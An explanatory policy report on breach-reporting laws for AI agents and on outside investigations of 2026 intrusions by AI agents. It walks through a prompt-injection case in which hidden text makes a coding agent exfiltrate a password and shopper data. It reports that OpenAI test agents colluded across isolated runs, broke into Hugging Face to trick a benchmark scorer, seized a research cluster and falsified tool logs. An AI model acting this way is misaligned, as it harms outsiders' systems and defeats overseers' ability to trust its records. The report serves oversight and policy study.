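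| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | The system's provider | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| State breach laws (US) | The business that owns the data | Unauthorised acquisition of listed kinds of personal information | Varies; 30 days in California and New York |
| SEC rule (US) | Companies with publicly traded shares | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides it is material |
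| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure companies, as CISA's final rule defines them | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment |

NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services, such as hospitals, energy suppliers, online marketplaces and cloud providers. It partly fills the gap for hosted agents, since their vendors may qualify as cloud providers. A small engineering firm would normally fall outside the directive. Incidents under NIS2 don't have to involve an attacker, so a hospital whose agent deletes the appointment schedule may have to report it. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late.

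The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to far more companies and also covers accidents. If the engineering firm in the earlier example were in the EU, it would have had to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning that the medical file had leaked. Because the file was about the employee's health, the firm would probably have had to tell the employee too. These duties would apply even if the firm blamed the office manager for the leak.

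A vendor that handles personal data for its customer must notify the customer of a breach "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes, set out in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) and the accompanying bills. The package would extend the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and require a report only when the risk to people is high. It would also create a single entry point for reports under several EU laws. The existing rules stand until the European Parliament and the member states approve the changes.

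A related package postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now start on December 2, 2027 instead of in August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on August 2, 2028 instead of in August 2027. A model that scores job applications would count as high-risk, but an ordinary mail or coding agent would not, so most agent vendors will have nothing to report under these rules even after the rules start.

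Every US state has a data breach law, but these laws cover fewer kinds of data than the GDPR. California's law covers a name with a social security number, or a login with its password, but not a name with a home address. Since January 1, 2026, companies have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify affected Californians. A vendor that only stores the data for someone else must tell the owner, which then notifies the individuals.

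The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. When it adopted the rule in 2023, it said that accidents can qualify, and the rule also covers systems a company uses but doesn't own. An expensive mistake by a hosted agent could therefore qualify, though most single failures will be too small to matter to investors. Banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the rule, partly because companies may have to disclose an attack before they have contained it. The rule will apply to Anthropic once its shares are listed.

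CIRCIA, a 2022 US law on incidents at critical infrastructure companies, creates no duty to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. In February 2026 it was still arranging public meetings about how many companies the rule should cover.

### A coding agent leaks a customer's data, hour by hour

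Suppose a US vendor sells a coding agent that developers install on their laptops, while the underlying model runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor has no office, representative, importer or distributor in the EU, and most of its European users are in Germany. One customer is a Belgian online marketplace with 300 employees.

At 9:00 on a Monday, a developer at the marketplace asks the agent to investigate a bug that a stranger has reported. Hidden text in the report makes the agent read a database password and a test file containing the names, addresses and phone numbers of 4,000 real shoppers. The agent sends both to the attacker.

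| Hour | Time | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 09:00 | The agent sends the data. Nobody notices, so no deadline starts |
| 30 | Tuesday 15:00 | The vendor's monitoring finds the same hidden text in several customers' sessions. The vendor begins its assessment |
| 34 | Tuesday 19:00 | The vendor is reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Its Cyber Resilience Act deadlines start |
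| 50 | Wednesday 11:00 | The vendor tells the marketplace what leaked. The marketplace's GDPR and NIS2 deadlines start |
| 58 | Wednesday 19:00 | The vendor's early warning to Germany's response team and ENISA is due |
| 74 | Thursday 11:00 | The marketplace's NIS2 early warning to Belgium's cyber security centre is due |
| 106 | Friday 19:00 | The vendor's fuller notice is due |
| 122 | Saturday 11:00 | The marketplace's GDPR notice to the Belgian data protection authority and its fuller NIS2 notice are due |

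If the vendor releases a fix on Thursday, it must file its final report within 14 days of releasing it. The marketplace's final NIS2 report is due a month after its fuller notice. The example assumes that the marketplace needs no further investigation to confirm the breach. European data protection authorities generally treat a company as aware of a breach once its supplier has told it.

The marketplace must give the required notices even though the flaw was the vendor's, because the marketplace decided how to use the shoppers' data. Forwarding the vendor's email to the authority would not be enough. The marketplace must also tell the shoppers without undue delay if they face a high risk, which is likely if the attacker has used the password to copy order histories or payment details. The authority may ask why a test file contained real customers' data, and the marketplace can hardly blame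 the vendor for that.

To fill in its notices, the marketplace needs facts that only the vendor may have:

- when attackers first used the flaw, and whether they are still using it
- the hidden text, and everything the agent read and sent in that session
- which versions of the agent were vulnerable
- whether the vendor's servers still hold a copy of the shoppers' data

The marketplace knows whose data was in the file and whether anyone has logged in with the stolen password. The GDPR allows it to report in stages, so it should not wait for the vendor's full investigation. If the marketplace chose zero data retention and kept no logs of its own, it may be impossible to reconstruct what the agent sent.

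US law adds little here. If the vendor is a public company and decides the following Monday that the incident is material, it must disclose the incident by that Friday. Names, addresses and phone numbers don't trigger California's breach law, even if some of the shoppers live there, but passwords to their accounts would have.

If the agent had run entirely in the browser, the vendor would probably not have had to report anything under the Cyber Resilience Act. It would still have had to tell the marketplace about the personal data, and might have had to report to a national authority as a cloud provider under NIS2.

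The authorities learn of the leak within 58 hours only because the vendor notices it on the second day. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find the earliest of the intrusions it disclosed in July 2026. If the vendor in this example took as long, both companies could meet every deadline and the authorities would still learn of the leak almost three months after it happened.

### Damage without an attacker or personal data

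Far fewer provisions of these laws apply to the agent that deleted the engineering firm's archived drawings to free disk space. The agent used permissions the firm had given it, nobody attacked it, and the drawings contain no personal data.

Nobody exploited a vulnerability, so the vendor would have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act only if the deletion counted as a severe incident. The Act's wording could be read that way, since the product failed to protect important data. But the vendor could answer that the agent deleted files as designed and merely misjudged which ones, and that the recitals suggest the rule is meant for attacks on the manufacturer. The firm is probably too small for NIS2 and outside its sectors. The GDPR and the state breach laws don't apply without personal data, the firm has no public shareholders, and the agent is not high-risk under the AI Act. Quite possibly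 no one has to report the deletion, although the vendor may have hundreds of customers whose agents could make the same mistake.

A law written with human attackers in mind can also be hard to apply to an agent that acts without instructions. When OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory in July, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties had not yet begun. If it happened today, JFrog would have to decide whether a model looking for a benchmark's answers is a "malicious actor". The model entered systems without permission, but it isn't obvious that either the model or OpenAI meant harm. The Act's exception for good-faith testing doesn't fit either, since the models didn't exploit the flaw to make Artifactory safer.

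In such a case, most of these duties also fall on the affected business rather than the developer. If a developer tells a business that a model has entered its database, the business may have to notify its regulator and its customers. But the same laws give the developer no general duty to tell the business, because the developer neither sold the product nor held the data on the business's behalf.

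### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of the current laws can point out that they already cover the failures most likely to hurt outsiders. A person whose medical file leaks has the same rights whether an agent, an employee or a thief caused the leak. Because the laws are not tied to a particular technology, legislators don't have to define an agent or revise a computing threshold every year. On this view, the deleted drawings are a matter for the firm and its vendor, which can set notice requirements in their contract.

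They can also argue that another law would mostly add paperwork. In the coding-agent example, two companies send five notices to authorities in 88 hours, while they are still trying to stop the attack. In *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the technology industry body DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to prevent such duplication. The Commission has aligned when a company becomes "aware" under the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and the GDPR, but not which events require a report. Orrick notes that the Commission may still issue guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together. The first of these duties is barely three months old, so it is too early to say that it has failed.

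One objection is that authorities will receive many facts about agent failures but be unable to see a pattern. A data protection authority learns whose data leaked, a response team learns which flaw attackers used, and investors learn how much the incident cost. None of these notices has to identify the model or describe the agent's actions step by step. If the same model causes 200 small accidents at 200 customers, each may fall below every reporting threshold, and only the vendor or the model developer could connect them.

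Relying on contracts also works less well for small buyers, who have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and it does nothing for a company that an agent breaks into. The existing laws seem adequate when an attack on an installed agent exposes personal data, provided someone detects the attack. They are much weaker for hosted agents and for harmful actions that nobody instructed.

Legislators could close most of that gap by requiring whoever operates or hosts an agent to tell affected customers and outsiders, within a fixed time, when the agent takes a significant action that nobody authorised. This wouldn't require another long report to a regulator. The engineering firm would then hear about other customers' deleted files before losing its own, and a company would learn of an intrusion even if the developer wanted to keep it quiet. The rule would depend heavily on what counts as "significant",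 and vendors that don't monitor their agents would have little to disclose.

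## Outside investigation and the limits of voluntary disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their accounts of the 2026 intrusions, and each held nearly all the records that could have contradicted its account. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents had done on its own servers, but it could not determine why they did it, whom else they had attacked, or when OpenAI first noticed something wrong. An outside investigator can look into such questions, but the company under investigation usually sets the terms.

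Several of those terms affect how far readers can trust the result. The investigator needs original records, because a company that selects the records can influence the conclusion without lying. She should be able to choose the questions and the period, or at least widen them when she finds relevant evidence outside the original scope. She needs the right to publish findings the company dislikes, and an income that doesn't depend on its goodwill. She also needs enough time to go through the records, which can be extremely long when hundreds of agents have been running for days.

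### Six days at OpenAI

Three outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, eight days after the company disclosed the attack, and spent six days at its offices over three visits.

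The investigators' access improved over time. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check this larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check, but it relied on a copy of the board that also came from OpenAI.

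The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research prototype behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The outside investigators had much less control over the scope. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models and their behaviour. At OpenAI's request, one question was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misconduct. This was a fair question, though it could have served as an excuse. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

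The agreement excluded the May message boards, the July 19 takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The June 27 alert fell within the agreed period, but none of the seven questions covered how staff responded to it, so the investigators could not examine the decision to let the test continue. That decision may have mattered more to Hugging Face than anything the agents wrote to one another.

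OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but it had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the terms of their work. They state that they have noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so some of the others appear only as paraphrases.

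METR's policy is not to take payment for such work, but the investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They needed the models because three people could not have read all the transcripts. A transcript of one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one full-time reader more than 30 years, and many of the transcripts were several times longer.

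### What the investigation added

Wijk and colleagues showed that the problem was much wider than a few unlucky runs. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in, and they recognised that it was outside their task.

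The investigation also suggested a different motive. The attack had looked like an attempt to steal a benchmark's answers, but many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

For anyone who investigates agents, the most important finding is that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained falsified entries in which an agent appeared to take one action while taking another. The investigators found only small tests, but could not rule out more skilful falsification that left no trace. Investigators normally trust an agent's tool log over its written reasoning, but here some agents had tampered with the log and made little effort to alter their reasoning.

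This finding also bears on the deception clause of California's SB 53. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, which supports the argument that they never set out to mislead OpenAI. A lawyer for the state could answer that the scorer was OpenAI's instrument, so trying to fool it was trying to mislead OpenAI.

### Whether the investigators were independent

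Wijk and colleagues list serious limits to their own investigation. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to get through the transcripts. These assistants made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the assistant's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

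A second limit is that outside investigators depend on companies to invite them in. In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. Any investigator who needs future invitations has the same problem, even one who takes no fee. Their candour makes their published findings more believable, but the absence of a criticism doesn't show that there was nothing to criticise, especially on subjects that OpenAI had kept out of scope.

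Gyges (2026) makes a broader objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

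The point about authority is the strongest. Few people understand frontier models well enough to investigate them, and many of those people know one another, so a strict rule on social ties might exclude everyone qualified. A law could give an investigator authority without excluding anyone. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in its published work, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the companies.

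### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess with Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good, and that reason will weaken as models improve. But they considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

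Outsiders cannot judge METR's low opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, because it rested partly on the examples the company withheld from the public report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review. It made no redactions, but even an unused veto matters, because readers see only the reviews the company allows.

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced better terms for later reviews. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its results. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

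METR published the first results in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could now tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

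| Review | Evidence METR could use | Company's power over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, interviews | Could redact non-public information | Some details and quotations |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
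| AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted a great deal when METR had seen a lot, and nothing when it had seen little. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a trade-off between how much investigators can see and how much they can publish is likely, because deeper access exposes them to more trade secrets. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers.

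Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, contrasts AI evaluation with financial auditing. An auditor can give a short opinion because accountants have agreed on what sound accounts look like. AI companies don't make standard claims that can be verified this way, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be public, since standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. The case for publication is stronger for incidents than for research in general, because the times of an intrusion, the systems affected and the date of the first warning would rarely help a competitor build a better model.

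### Inquiries that can compel answers

OpenAI also retained CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to assist its lawyers, and the public cannot easily check that work. Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers after a breach because US law protects much of the material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for litigation. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. Still, OpenAI's lawyers had no duty to publish whatever CrowdStrike found.

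State officials have tried to get answers by other means. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were asking OpenAI to account for the Hugging Face attack. Their letter could not force OpenAI to reply, but according to the trade publication Forkast, it warned that failure to preserve documents could lead to sanctions. The letter covered testing procedures, unreleased models and earlier incidents in which models had used public credentials and left notes for later versions. Companies routinely delete old logs, so an early warning can preserve evidence for later investigators.

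Alabama, a coalition member, went further on August 24. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, which a court can enforce. California opened a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

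CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that in a suit filed on November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. He alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, the state received far less, over a longer time, than three researchers with no legal power, who received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts in under three weeks.

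The difference is understandable, because researchers who want to understand a model's behaviour pose less danger to a company than a prosecutor who may use each document in court. Voluntary access gave Wijk and colleagues much more detail about one attack, but their agreement did not let them ask whether it was part of a wider pattern. By compelling disclosure, Bonta's office obtained OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control. California's complaint also refers to attacks on foreign government databases that held health information.

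### The argument against relying on voluntary disclosure

The case against leaving disclosure to the companies has four premises:

1. A company that discloses an incident bears costs that it might have avoided by staying silent.
2. Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that had no incidents from one that published none, so silence looks like safety.
3. Nobody can count the incidents that companies did not publish, so a silent company runs little risk of exposure.
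4. Companies often respond to such incentives.

If all four are true, the public cannot rely on voluntary disclosure to learn of serious incidents, even if most people at these companies are honest.

The first premise has good support. OpenAI's admissions appear in a state's lawsuit, and the FTC has demanded incident records from both OpenAI and Anthropic. However, disclosure did not cause all of this legal scrutiny. Hugging Face had already called the FBI and published its own account, so OpenAI would have faced an investigation anyway, and probably a harsher one if it had hidden its role.

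The second premise has been less true since July 2026. Once several developers had disclosed intrusions, a laboratory that ran similar tests and reported nothing began to look careless or secretive, though reporting nothing still looks normal for a vendor of ordinary business agents.

Statisticians have a partial answer to the third premise. When two sources find incidents independently, the overlap between them can be used to estimate the total. Suppose a company publishes 20 incidents, outside researchers find ten, and four appear on both lists. This suggests that the company published about 40% of all incidents, so the total would be about 50. The method fails if one list influences the other, as happened when OpenAI confirmed the German wiki case only after journalists had found it. Such a confirmation adds a case to the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Developers also rarely name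 the organisations whose systems their models entered, so outsiders often can't match the lists.

The evidence from 2026 is most mixed on the fourth premise. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and publish three incidents that it could probably have kept private. Anthropic has also volunteered unflattering facts in its risk report. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several lapses in training and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

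In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, reports that these transcripts contained a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. This probably explains why Anthropic counted four models in its stock market filing after counting three in its July post. The report came out at least 221 days after the intrusion. After finding this intrusion, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review 9.2 million of them more closely. It found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out less severe cases that it did not describe.

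This is evidence that voluntary disclosure can spread from one company to another. It also shows that an outside investigation can be useful before the investigators read anything, because the company has to put its records in order for them. But Anthropic had special reasons to be open that summer. Three of its incidents came from a test environment that other developers also used, so the story could have come out through Irregular or a competitor. The whole industry was also under scrutiny, so disclosure may have been less damaging than staying silent.

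The first disclosure also came from a victim, Hugging Face. If the agents had targeted a company with weaker monitoring, Anthropic might have had no reason to search its logs in July. Voluntary disclosure seems to work reasonably well once one serious incident is public, but it is much less dependable for revealing the first one.

### Confidential sharing, near-miss reports and a standing investigator

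Confidential sharing among developers would be the easiest reform. If OpenAI had told other laboratories in late June that its agents were escaping from tests, Anthropic could have searched its transcripts a month earlier. Developers could use the Frontier Model Forum for such warnings. But a private exchange would not help the owner of a compromised website, and companies might treat it as a substitute for telling anyone else. A rule could prevent that by letting developers share early warnings in confidence only if they also notify affected outsiders.

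A scheme that protects people who report near misses would address the fear of punishment. US aviation has had one since 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. The scheme doesn't protect people who commit crimes or cause accidents.

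An AI version of the confidential reporting scheme for pilots would suit events like the July takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which harmed no outsider. Sources would be harder to conceal, though, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone in the industry could identify the source of a report about hundreds of agents that share a message board. The scheme could protect individual employees more easily than it could protect companies, and on-call staff may be the first to notice a problem. Protection should end where an agent has entered somebody else's system, because otherwise a company could use a confidential report to avoid telling the victim.

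A standing investigator would meet more of the conditions for a credible account. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can issue subpoenas and chooses its own questions. It publishes its findings but cannot fine anyone, and US law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers contribute engineers to its investigations, but not lawyers. An AI board on this model could have asked OpenAI about the June 27 alert without first agreeing on a scope or needing another invitation.

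Cybersecurity offers a less encouraging precedent. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power. In its report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the cause online for months, and found that it was corrected only after repeated questions. An outside investigator can achieve this kind of result even without compulsion. But the department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so a board for AI would need its own basis in law.

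Developers have begun to offer a form of oversight between an invited review and a permanent regulator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September that embedded evaluators would "report incidents" as well as check safety practices, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them. Embedded evaluators could still learn of an incident within hours, unlike a board that arrives afterwards. To be useful, they would need the right to notify victims and authorities, and the company could not be allowed to withdraw that right.

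They would also need to search old records, because general reviews can miss specific events. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would operate outside their developers' control. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already entered an outside system that January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August.

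The cost of a standing investigator would be modest. The Hugging Face investigation took three people six days on site, or 18 working days. Giving the same attention to 80 losses of control would take 1,440 working days, about a year's work for six people, and most of the 80 were probably much simpler. Funding these jobs might be easier than finding six people with the necessary skills who don't want to work at a frontier laboratory.
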